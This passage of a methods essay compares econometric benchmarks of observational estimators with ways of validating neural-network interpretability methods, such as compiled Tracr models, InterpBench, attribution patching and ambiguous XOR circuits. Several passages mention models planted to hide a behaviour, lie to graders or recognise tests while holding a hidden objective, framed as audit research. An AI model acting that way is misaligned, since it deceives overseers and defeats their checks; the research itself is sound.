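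3. The two untreated groups are alike in place, timing, measurement and whatever else happens to them during the study. Otherwise the estimator gets the blame for a difference between cities or questionnaires.
4. The people who analyse each half don't know the result of the other. An analyst who knows that the benchmark is $886 may keep revising a model until it gives something close, without meaning to cheat.
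5. The experiment is sound, with proper randomization, little dropout and nobody switching groups. Otherwise an estimator can lose marks for disagreeing with a wrong answer. In one test, based on a programme to prevent school dropout, the randomized groups at two sites already differed before the programme began.
6. The observational study is a good example of its type. Otherwise a failure may only reflect careless use. One test on class size in Tennessee matched kindergarten pupils on characteristics such as sex, race and free school lunches, with no earlier test scores.
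7. The researchers have a standard for how close the two estimates must be. Otherwise they can call almost any pair of numbers similar or different.

Whether the sixth criterion is right depends on the purpose of the test. It suits a researcher who wants to know how well a method can work at its best. A government deciding whether to trust the evaluations it receives needs to know how well the method works as people ordinarily use it, including when they use it poorly. LaLonde's study was closer to the second kind of test, since it used the surveys and estimators of its day.

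### When observational estimates agreed

Twelve within-study comparisons from the decade or so before 2008 covered topics well beyond job training. In eight of them, the observational estimate came reasonably close to the experimental one. In two, the estimates agreed under some analyses but not others, and in the other two they disagreed. The estimates agreed most clearly under three conditions.

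When a cutoff decides who gets a treatment, a regression-discontinuity design compares people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should be nearly alike. Kentucky assigned unemployed people to job training using a score that predicted long-term unemployment, and it randomized people whose scores lay near the cutoff. The experiment and the regression-discontinuity design could therefore estimate the effect for the same people. The experimental estimate of the gain in annual earnings was about $1,350, and the regression-discontinuity estimates ranged from about $715 to $1,350, depending on the estimator. The differences were rarely statistically significant, but the standard errors were large, so this is weak evidence that the two designs agree.

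Estimates also agreed when researchers chose whole comparison groups that already resembled the treated group, especially on earlier values of the outcome, and preferably came from the same area. Welfare offices within one city are an example. Another comes from PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that reached eligible villages in stages. In eligible villages still waiting for the programme, 51% of children aged 13 to 16 were in school, compared with 48% in the experiment's control villages, and the difference was not reliable.

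The remaining condition is that researchers know what determined who was treated and have measured it. When the Mexican comparison group also included villages too rich for PROGRESA, school enrolment among its poor teenagers was 58%, ten percentage points higher than among the controls. PROGRESA selected households using a score for material welfare, and the researchers had the variables used to calculate it. Adjusting for those variables removed essentially all of the gap. Adjusting only for what most surveys contain, such as age, sex and the schooling of the household head, removed little of it.

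Theory gives good reasons to expect agreement under these conditions, but the evidence for each condition comes from only two or three comparisons. Methodologists attributed the two clear failures to weak observational designs, and the designs do look weak. But they made that judgement knowing which comparisons had failed, and blinding the analysts is supposed to prevent that kind of bias.

### Randomizing people into an experiment or a choice

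Shadish, Clark and Steiner, in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?* (2008), met most of the criteria at once. They randomly assigned 445 psychology students to one of two arms. In the first, 235 students were randomly assigned a 15-minute lesson in either advanced vocabulary or algebra. In the second, 210 students chose between the same two lessons; 131 chose vocabulary and 79 chose algebra. Students from both arms sat in the same sessions and then took the same test in both subjects.

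Because the researchers also randomized who got a choice, the two arms should differ only in how students ended up in their lessons. Before the assignment, the researchers had measured 25 characteristics that might affect students' choices or test scores, including earlier test results, anxiety about mathematics, and how much students liked each subject.

Students who chose mathematics tended to be better at it already, so the free-choice arm exaggerated the effect of the lesson. The researchers measured how much of this bias an adjustment removed with

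$$1 - \frac{|\hat\tau_{\text{adjusted}} - \hat\tau_{\text{experiment}}|}{|\hat\tau_{\text{unadjusted}} - \hat\tau_{\text{experiment}}|}.$$

| Estimated effect of the lesson | Mathematics (out of 18) | Bias removed | Vocabulary (out of 30) | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized arm | 4.01 | | 8.25 | |
| Free choice, no adjustment | 5.01 | | 9.00 | |
| Free choice, regression on measured characteristics | 3.85 | 84% | 8.21 | 94% |
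| Free choice, grouped by propensity score | 3.72 | 71% | 8.15 | 86% |
| Free choice, propensity score from sex, age, marital status and race only | 4.84 | 17% | 8.77 | 30% |

Ordinary regression did at least as well as most of the propensity-score methods. The choice of characteristics to adjust for mattered much more than the choice of method. Adjusting for only the four that any survey would contain left most of the bias and made one version of the mathematics estimate slightly worse than it was with no adjustment.

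An analyst who had only those four characteristics would have had no warning, because the adjustment balanced them well between the two lessons and the standard check would have found no problem. But of all 25 characteristics, only 16 met a common standard for similar spread in the two groups, compared with 17 before any adjustment. The four convenient variables missed things like a liking for mathematics, which was related both to choosing the mathematics lesson and to scoring well on the mathematics test.

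The percentages in the table look more precise than they are. The bias in the mathematics estimate was 1.00 point, but the standard errors of the two estimates imply an uncertainty of about 0.65 points in that difference. The study therefore barely establishes that there was a bias to remove, and it does not establish that regression removed 84% of it rather than, say, 60%. Shadish and colleagues call the evidence of a difference borderline. In a comment published with the study, Roderick Little, Qi Long and Xihong Lin add that the differences between regression and propensity scores were very small compared with sampling error.

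Donald Rubin's comment concerns the benchmark, since a single random draw can produce unbalanced groups. In the randomized arm, 12% of the students assigned to vocabulary were men with mathematics-heavy majors, compared with 6% of those assigned to mathematics. Rubin argued that when an experiment serves as the standard for other methods, researchers should check the balance before the lessons start, draw again if it is poor, and correct any remaining imbalance before they look at the outcomes.

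We may also learn little about a year of job training from a 15-minute lesson. Jennifer Hill points out in her comment that real programmes last for months or years, that people drop out of them, and that some of the most important questions can't be studied with an experiment. The researchers replied that these complications make a failed comparison hard to interpret. If a third of the participants drop out, a wrong estimate might be due to the adjustment or to the dropouts. Both points seem right to me. Removing the complications makes a test easier to interpret, but it also makes the test less like the cases where people need the method.

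Even this design depends on an assumption, which Chiu and Dahabreh (2026), in *Comparing randomized trials*, state formally for pairs of trials and extend to benchmarking studies. Taking part in a study can itself change people's outcomes, for example through extra attention. Let $Y^{s,a}$ be a person's outcome under the conditions of study $s$ with treatment $a$. Two studies can still agree if

$$Y^{1,1} - Y^{1,0} = Y^{0,1} - Y^{0,0},$$

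so that study conditions may shift the outcomes as long as they leave the effect of the treatment alone. Suppose that students who get to choose are in a better mood and score a point higher in mathematics whichever lesson they attend. That does no harm to the comparison. If having a choice makes them work harder only on the subject they picked, the two arms have different true effects, and a perfect estimator would appear to be biased.

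### How close is close enough?

Checking whether both studies found a statistically significant effect is an unreliable way to judge agreement, even when nothing is wrong with either study. Steiner, Sheehan and Wong call this kind of measure conclusion-based in *Correspondence Measures for Assessing Replication Success*. Suppose two identical studies each have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Both detect it with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and both miss it with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. Their results match only 68% of the time, so a flawless method would fail this test in almost a third of cases.

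It is better to look at the distance $d$ between the two estimates. A difference test asks whether $d$ is too large to be chance, which at the usual 5% level means $|d| > 1.96 \times \text{SE}$, where SE is the standard error of $d$. The weakness of this test is that small, noisy studies pass it most easily. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the other side. The researcher names a tolerance $\delta$ in advance, presumes that the estimates differ by at least that much, and accepts agreement only if the data rule this out, which requires

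$$|d| + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < \delta.$$

Steiner and Wong (2018), in *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons*, recommend combining the two in what they and Sheehan call a correspondence test, which has four possible results.

| | Within the tolerance | Not shown to be within it |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | The estimates agree | The data can't settle it |
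| Significant difference | They differ, but by too little to matter | The estimates disagree |

The trimmed PSID sample from Imbens and Xu's reanalysis shows why the top right cell is needed. Its experimental benchmark is $306, with a standard error of $986. The trainees cancel out of $d$, so its error comes from the controls and the survey members. If the three groups contribute about equally, $d$ also has a standard error of about $986. This example uses a tolerance of $1,000 in annual earnings, which was once proposed for job-training studies but never became standard.

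Even if the two estimates were identical, the equivalence test would fail, because $1.645 \times 986$ is about $1,622, which exceeds the $1,000 margin. The difference test detects a difference only if the estimates are more than $1,933 apart. So observational estimates of −$1,500 and $2,100 would both be "not significantly different" from the benchmark, although they would lead to opposite decisions about the programme. The study would need about eight times as many people to have an 80% chance of confirming agreement when the two methods truly agree.

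The tolerance also has to be tight enough to fail a method that ignores the data and always estimates zero. With a tolerance of $1,000, that method would pass against a benchmark of $306, or even LaLonde's $886, so passing would not show that an estimator can detect an effect of that size.

### What 663 experiments added

A within-study comparison built on a single experiment can't show how often a method fails. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, each with at least a million users in its test group. These came from 563 studies, since each pairing of a test group with a control group counted as an experiment. Many experiments tracked several outcomes, such as page views, additions to a shopping basket and purchases, which gave 1,673 results to compare.

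In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose a control group that would never see the advertisement. The rest, the test group, could see it, but typically about a quarter didn't, because they rarely logged in or because other advertisers won the space. For the observational estimate, the researchers set the control group aside and compared users in the test group who saw the advertisement with those who didn't. Place, period and measurement were therefore the same for everyone. The researchers also scaled the experimental result so that both methods estimated the effect on users who saw the advertisement.

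To adjust for differences between these users, the researchers had data on more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, past activity, and Facebook's prediction of whether the user would respond. One method grouped users by propensity score. The other, double machine learning, used one model to predict who saw the advertisement and another to predict who bought, and combined them so that small errors in either had little effect on the estimate. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the outcome among those who saw it.

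| Type of outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

These gaps are far too large to ignore, although with samples this large a difference test could also detect trivial ones. An advertiser relying on the better method would typically think an advertisement was three to five times as effective as it was. Both methods were usually less biased than a plain comparison of users who saw the advertisement with users who didn't. But double machine learning removed at least 80% of the bias for only 20% of early outcomes, 42% of middle ones and 31% of late ones.

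Gordon and colleagues think the errors came more from the data than from the models. Facebook chooses which advertisement to show a user by running an auction at that moment, and it doesn't normally keep the details for later analysis. The 5,000 characteristics describe the user well but don't fully record how the user came to see the advertisement. This fits the Mexican and student results, where adjustment worked when researchers had measured the actual reasons for selection.

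There were also enough experiments to compare errors across types of campaign. Errors were smaller in campaigns aimed at new customers than in those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, and smaller when few people would have bought without the ads. They remained large even in these cases. All the campaigns ran on Facebook within a few months, so the 1,673 results are strong evidence about how Facebook selects users but much weaker evidence about other kinds of selection.

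### When the known answer is simulated

Experiments are expensive, and a researcher can get a known answer more cheaply by simulating the data. The researcher specifies who gets treated and how the treatment affects them, so the true effect is known exactly. The researcher can also generate as many datasets as needed, which makes it possible to measure how often a method's confidence intervals contain the correct value. A single experiment cannot show this. Karim (2026), in *Best for which estimand?*, generated 1,000 datasets in each of 31 scenarios and found that 95% confidence intervals from a common formula contained the correct value only 77% and 82% of the time for two matching methods.

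Simulations are less useful for choosing an estimator for a real problem. The basic reason, according to Shadish and colleagues, is that the researcher has to specify the selection process, which nobody knows in a real observational study. As a partial remedy, Hill suggests keeping the recorded characteristics and treatments of real people and inventing only their outcomes, which makes the simulation much more realistic.

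But if the invented outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics and the treatment, unconfoundedness is true by construction. The test then favors estimators that rely on this assumption, even though it may be false in real data. Hill accepts that simulations can't directly test the assumption, and suggests adding invented characteristics that the estimator doesn't see. This shows how much hidden differences of a given strength would bias the estimate, but not whether the real data contain any.

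The size of that damage also depends on the settings. When Karim left an important characteristic out of the adjustment, the error was 0.45 to 0.50 on the log scale used for the effects. In a second simulated population, where Karim made this kind of confounding mild, the same omission produced an error of only 0.014 to 0.018. A researcher who saw only the second simulation might conclude that the omission hardly matters.

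Karim's main finding concerns the estimand, the quantity a method is meant to estimate. The study compares methods for treatments that people start at different times, such as a heart transplant, and measures effects with hazard ratios, which compare the rate of death with and without treatment. Even without selection bias, the hazard ratio for a whole population can differ from the ratio among people with the same characteristics, in which case there is no single true ratio for every method to estimate. For instance, if a treatment halves everyone's risk, the frailest untreated people die soonest, so the surviving untreated group becomes healthier and the population ratio moves towards one.

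Each of the two matching methods was close to correct for its own estimand, the effect among people who were actually treated. When both were scored against one shared "truth", they appeared to be off by 0.32 and 0.33 on the log scale, or a ratio about 1.4 times too large. The best method also changed with the question. A regression that adjusts for individual characteristics came closest in 22 of the 31 scenarios when the target was the effect among similar people, while a method based on initial assignment came closest in 24 when the target was the effect of that assignment. In the second simulated population, the best method still changed, but less often.

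The ranking changes again if the benchmark penalises noise as well as bias. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so an estimator aimed at the wrong quantity can beat an unbiased one aimed at the right quantity whenever

$$\Delta^2 < V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two quantities and the $V$s are the variances of the on-target and off-target estimators. This happened often. For the effect among treated people, the assignment-based method had the lowest mean squared error in 20 scenarios on one version of the target and 23 on the other, although it estimates something else.

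Interpretability benchmarks can have the same flaw. If a benchmark scored probes and activation patching against one list of "important" layers, a probe could get a lower score for correctly finding information in a layer that the network doesn't use.

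## What can stand in for the experiment when the method explains a neural network?

When someone claims that a neural network's behaviour depends on a particular component, researchers can run a real equivalent of LaLonde's experiment by changing the component and measuring what happens. No experiment directly reveals what a network represents, which algorithm it runs or what its goals are, so to test claims about these, researchers build networks about which they know something in advance. Such tests are closer to an economist's simulation than to a within-study comparison, and several incompatible answers may pass them equally well.

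Let $M$ be a model. (The patching formulas earlier used $M$ for a score; here it is the network itself.) Let $T(M)$ be a true statement about the model, and $A(M)$ the statement that an interpretability method produces. A test against a known answer measures the distance between them,

$$d\big(A(M),\, T(M)\big).$$

For LaLonde's men, $T$ was $886, $A$ was an estimate such as −$8,067, and $d$ was the gap between them in dollars. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats an interpretability question as a function of the network's causal structure, and a method as an estimator that may or may not be right on average.

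The form of $T(M)$ depends on the claim. For a claim about location, $T(M)$ is a number that anyone with the weights can calculate: the change in the output when a researcher replaces a component's activation in a stated way. For a claim about representation, such as "this feature stands for French text", $T(M)$ has to cover both which texts activate the feature and how later layers use it. For a claim about an algorithm, $T(M)$ is a series of steps matched to the components that carry them out. Measuring $d$ is awkward in this case because a method may get the steps right but one component wrong.

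An objective is even harder to check. "The model tries to please its graders, even by lying" describes what the model would do across many situations, so a single run of the network isn't enough to verify it. In practice, $d$ is usually a judge's verdict on whether an investigator's description of the objective matches the intended one.

### Five sources of a known answer

The most complete answers come from Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. For example, if the program computes what fraction of the letters so far are x, one MLP marks each x and one attention head averages the marks. The programmer knows every step and where it happens, but the weights don't resemble those that ordinary training produces.

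InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that still implement known programs, but with trained weights. The training procedure, as summarised in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), swaps an activation inside the transformer and the matching variable in the compiled model, then adjusts the weights until the two outputs agree. A penalty discourages components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. Because the source program specifies each component's role, the paper could label 163 components in 84 circuits.

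The known answer is a little less exact than with compiled weights. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the intended circuit in each of ten InterpBench models and replaced the activations outside it with activations from other inputs. The circuits gave the same answer as the whole model on 97.33% to 100% of new prompts. Geng and colleagues also had to convert the circuits from lists of components to lists of connections, and copying only the listed connections could leave out part of the computation.

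| Source of the answer | What the tester knows | What the tester doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled weights | Every step of the algorithm and the component that carries it out | Whether trained networks are organised in a similar way |
| Weights trained to follow a known algorithm | Which component should hold each variable, and how closely swapping it matches the program | What else the weights compute, especially on unusual inputs |
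| Synthetic data with known features | Which features generated each input | Whether the network represents those features, and in what form |
| Planted behaviour | The training data, and how the model behaves when tested | Which internal change produces the behaviour, and whether the model has the aim its trainers intended |
| Natural case with an independently established cause | What caused the behaviour, such as a batch of faulty training data | How the network produces the behaviour |

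Only the top two rows give direct knowledge of a mechanism. Suppose researchers generate data from a hundred features, two of which always occur together. The network may well store that pair as one feature. A sparse autoencoder that finds the merged feature would be scored as missing one of the hundred, even though it describes the network correctly.

Similarly, researchers who plant a behaviour in a model may not know how the model produces it. Suppose they train a model to recommend one brand of shoe and deny doing so. The model could have acquired a general aim of promoting the brand, or a separate habit for each kind of question about shoes. In either case, an investigator would be right to report that the model favours the brand, but may be wrong to report a hidden aim, and the training documents don't show whether the model has one.

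Knowing a task completely does not establish which mechanism a network uses to perform it. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, where the rules of proof were fixed. They then examined whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights held at zero used the same circuit. The two circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline. They overlapped much more when compared by their ten top-scoring attention heads, but much of that agreement came from how ties were broken. Many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule.

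The table leaves out a common benchmark, the circuits that researchers have published for pretrained models such as GPT-2. Geng and colleagues rightly distinguish these from the built-in circuits of InterpBench. A published circuit is the output of earlier interpretability work, so a method's score against it measures agreement between two fallible methods. An economist would have the same problem if she checked one observational estimate against another.

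### Why a planted mechanism is more like a simulation

LaLonde's benchmark and his estimates concerned the same trainees, but a network with a built-in mechanism is usually not the one a company wants to deploy. Let $M_0$ be the company's model and $M_1$ the built one. The test measures the method's error on the built model, $d(A(M_1), T(M_1))$, but the safety case depends on its error on the company's model, $d(A(M_0), T(M_0))$. To use the first as evidence about the second, we must assume that the method errs about equally on both models.

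Planting a behaviour in a copy of $M_0$ makes the assumption more plausible, since most of the network stays nearly as it was. But the researchers have still changed what the method is supposed to find, and a method can detect an added effect without correctly measuring the one that was already there. Suppose an economist added $5,000 to every trainee's recorded earnings and checked whether an estimator detected the increase. Simply subtracting the comparison group's average earnings from the trainees' would pass this test. With LaLonde's PSID-1 comparison group, that estimate would rise by exactly $5,000, from −$15,578 to −$10,578, even though the original estimate was wrong by more than $16,000.

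A behaviour planted in a network may be easier to find than a natural one. Trainers usually add it late, by briefly training the model on a narrow set of documents, whereas a natural objective might develop alongside everything else the model learns. The planted behaviour could also be harder to find if the trainers taught the model to hide it, and studying planted cases alone cannot show which is true.

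This is Hill's compromise from the previous section, in which an economist keeps real people's characteristics and simulates their outcomes. A compiled model is entirely simulated, and like other simulations it can favor a method by satisfying its assumptions. Each step of the program has its own place in the weights, so a method that assumes this separation is tested where the assumption is true, just as some estimators are when the simulated data satisfy unconfoundedness.

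One advantage of simulations is that researchers can build hundreds of networks, with and without a given behaviour, and count both misses and false alarms. LaLonde had only one programme to test against, and even the 663 advertising experiments took Facebook's resources.

### Checking a shortcut against the full measurement

The closest thing to a true within-study comparison tests a more modest claim, about how much each component affects an output. Activation patching measures this directly but needs a separate run of the network for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation.

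Let $L(a)$ be the output score as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the rest of the input held fixed, and let $\delta$ be the change that the researcher wants to make. The true effect and the estimate are

$$\Delta = L(a + \delta) - L(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla L(a) \cdot \delta .$$

The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point stays the same over the whole change. Both quantities concern the same network, input, component and change, so nothing like LaLonde's differences in place or questionnaire can explain a gap between them. The researcher can also calculate $\Delta$ almost exactly on the model that the company means to deploy.

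Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made an early comparison of attribution patching estimates with activation patching effects in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, using the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the slope of the best-fitting line was 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching overestimated effects by about a factor of two. On two of three tasks, however, the circuits they found with attribution patching matched the published ones better than those found by a slower method that uses activation patching itself.

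One explanation for how an approximation can beat the method it approximates is that finding a circuit requires only a rough ranking, so errors in the size of the estimated effects may not matter much. Another is that the methods were scored on agreement with published circuits, rather than on how well they predict the effect of an intervention. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that published circuits are imperfect.

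Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the shortcut misses important components. One is saturation, where the function is nearly flat at the starting point but steep further along. For example, if an attention weight is given by the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, moving $z$ from 6 to −2 lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of 0.878. The slope at 6 predicts a change of only 0.020.

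The other is cancellation. Suppose a component directly raises the score by 1.00 and indirectly lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the shortcut overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, as 0.99, the total comes out as 0.01 and the component looks negligible.

These misses matter more than false alarms, because researchers can use activation patching to recheck the components with the largest estimates, but have no reason to recheck those that seem unimportant. Kramár and colleagues corrected for both problems and proposed a check for remaining misses, in which the researcher patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and calculates an upper limit on any effect still hidden among them. On models with up to 12 billion parameters, the shortcut found the important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried. They compared rankings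 but did not examine whether the estimated effect sizes were right.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) did examine the sizes, across 14 combinations of model and task. It measures the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Task | Models | Error of the shortcut | Error after correcting for curvature in five steps |
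|---|---|---|---|
| Working out which of two people received something | 5 | 15% to 22% | 3% to 18% |
| Completing a date range with a later year | 4 | 7% to 44% | 7% to 23% (three models) |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 42% to 69% | 32% to 64% |

The shortcut did worst on factual recall, and the correction helped least there. In GPT-2, an attention head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the shortcut, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept only the shortcut's top 20 heads would have dropped it.

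The correction adds the next term in the mathematical expansion, so that

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla L(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $L$, which describe how the slope itself changes. Applied in a single step it usually helped, but for one model it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for the expansion to hold. Splitting the change into five steps brought the error down to 18%.

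The size of the added term relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning, the "red flag" that Dehejia wanted from an estimator. Zhang and Wang had the true effects, so they could measure how well the warning worked. In one model with 410 million parameters, it caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct.

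The errors turned out not to come from layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations, although researchers had reasonably suspected it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the step from GPT-2 Small did not noticeably improve the shortcut.

Validating the shortcut on one network also gives little evidence that it will work on another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, ran the same check on two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The correlation between the shortcut and the full intervention was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no relation. When they reversed directions in π0.5's instructions, such as changing "left" to "right", the shortcut gave the largest positive effect of any change they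 tried, while the full intervention gave a negative one.

A few exact measurements on the new network can reveal errors in the method's estimates and partly correct them. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that, on a given prompt, the errors for many components are in the same direction. They measured a small, representative sample exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error. On a model with 9 billion parameters, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to recheck the largest estimates. The correction also helped on a model with 32 billion parameters.

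The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Those components did not represent the rest, just as LaLonde's household heads did not represent the trainees. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were also unreliable. They cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% for one model on the task about two people.

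All these studies treat the results of activation patching as the correct answer. Patching does correctly measure the effect of one particular replacement, but it is a less reliable guide to a component's importance. Kramár and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for a change, so patching a component the network normally relies on can have little effect. Averaging over many prompts can also hide a component that matters for only one name.

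### When several explanations pass the same tests

For algorithms, there may be no single $T(M)$ to find. A simple example is exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A only | B only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

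A network could calculate "A or B" and "A and B", then answer 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Or it could calculate "A only" and "B only", then answer 1 when either is true. The outputs are identical, so a researcher has to examine the network's internal calculations to tell which method it uses.

Looking inside a network doesn't always show which explanation is correct. Imagine a neuron whose activation is the sum of two binary inputs, A and B, so that it is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four input combinations. The neuron computes "A or B" if every value above 0.5 counts as "on", but "A and B" if only values above 1.5 do. The rest of the network rules out some such readings, but more than one may remain. The location of a computation can also be ambiguous. If two neurons carry the same value and either is enough to produce the output, then circuits containing the left neuron,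 the right one or both all reproduce the output perfectly.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

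They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. In this stricter test, replacing those neurons' activations with their values on another input had to change the network's output exactly as changing the matching step would change the algorithm's output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

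When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though not to one, and the reduction levelled off after four gates.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four distinct inputs, so an unusually wide range of explanations can fit. A language model has to handle far more inputs, which may rule out many of the competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they could not search the whole network.

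LaLonde lacked a fact, what the trainees would have earned without the training, and a control group supplied it. Méloux and colleagues had every weight and could make any intervention, but the ambiguity remained because they had no criterion strict enough to select one explanation. Choosing the simplest still left more than one, and it is doubtful that one extra neuron should disqualify an otherwise good explanation. They suggest that stricter rules might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network that it leaves out.

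Joshi and colleagues have a useful term for what remains, an equivalence class, meaning a set of hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can tell apart. If $[T(M)]$ is the set of correct descriptions, a fair test measures the distance to the nearest of them,

$$\min_{t \,\in\, [T(M)]} d\big(A(M),\, t\big).$$

A compiled model's source program is one correct description of it, but a method that returns a different valid description shouldn't lose marks. The tester has to define the set of acceptable descriptions before seeing the method's answer, because otherwise almost any failure can be excused as another valid description.

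### Judging an explanation by its use

One reply is that an explanation of a network doesn't have to be unique to be good, as long as it lets people predict or control what the network does. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues present this view of explanation as reasonable and illustrate it with a dispute. Makelov and colleagues objected that a certain kind of intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that people could still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the model's behaviour. The two sides were partly judging explanations by different standards.

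The reply is attractive in practice because researchers can test predictions on the deployed model without knowing its mechanism. But they have to test the predictions directly, since the usual scores are an unreliable substitute. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally sized circuits that four discovery methods had found in pretrained models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score on a standard faithfulness measure matched fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. Some disagreement is expected, since the score compares whole probability distributions and the matching counts only final answers.

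Whether rival explanations are equally useful also depends on where people want to use them. A model that behaves well in every test may have no hidden objective, or it may have one and recognise when it is being tested. Both explanations fit every test so far, so a developer who only wants to forecast the next test result can use either. A developer deciding whether to give the model access to company servers needs to know which is correct, because the two explanations predict different behaviour there.

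## Do circuit-finding methods recover circuits that are known in advance?

On small networks built to follow a known program, ACDC (which removes connections one at a time) and attribution patching with integrated gradients both recover the circuit well. Plain attribution patching does much worse. Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so researchers mostly compare methods on these models by faithfulness scores. These scores sometimes rank a worse circuit above a better one, and how often this happens depends heavily on the values used to replace the removed parts of the network.

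### From a program to a set of weights

Each kind of instruction in RASP, the language that Tracr compiles, corresponds to something a transformer can do. The letter-counting program from the previous section is the three-line running example in *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023).

| Line of the program | What it does | Where Tracr puts it |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | Marks every x with 1 and every other letter with 0 | The first MLP |
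| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Picks out, for each position, that position and all earlier ones | The attention pattern of a head in the second layer |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Averages the marks over the positions picked out | The values that the same head carries forward |

Tracr first builds a graph of the steps and lists every value that each step can produce. It then translates each step separately, turning steps that work on one position at a time into MLPs and steps that move information between positions into attention heads. Finally, it arranges these parts in layers so that each step comes after the steps it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices.

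Every variable gets its own place in the residual stream. In this network the stream holds 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The head can take an average because Tracr gives all the selected positions the same high attention score, so each of $n$ selected positions receives a weight very close to $1/n$. The calculation for the input "xacx" goes as follows.

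| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on each letter so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Fraction from the head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The network also has an attention layer before the MLP and another MLP after the head, because each transformer block has an attention layer followed by an MLP. Neither of these extra layers does anything here, so a circuit-finding method should return only the first MLP, the second attention layer and the connections they use.

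An obvious objection to testing on compiled models is that their weights look nothing like trained ones. Most of the weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions (superposition). Anyone who printed a compiled network's residual stream could more or less read off the answer. Lindner and colleagues accept this and recommend treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". A method that fails on compiled models isn't necessarily a bad one either, since it might reasonably rely on some property of trained networks that compiled ones lack.

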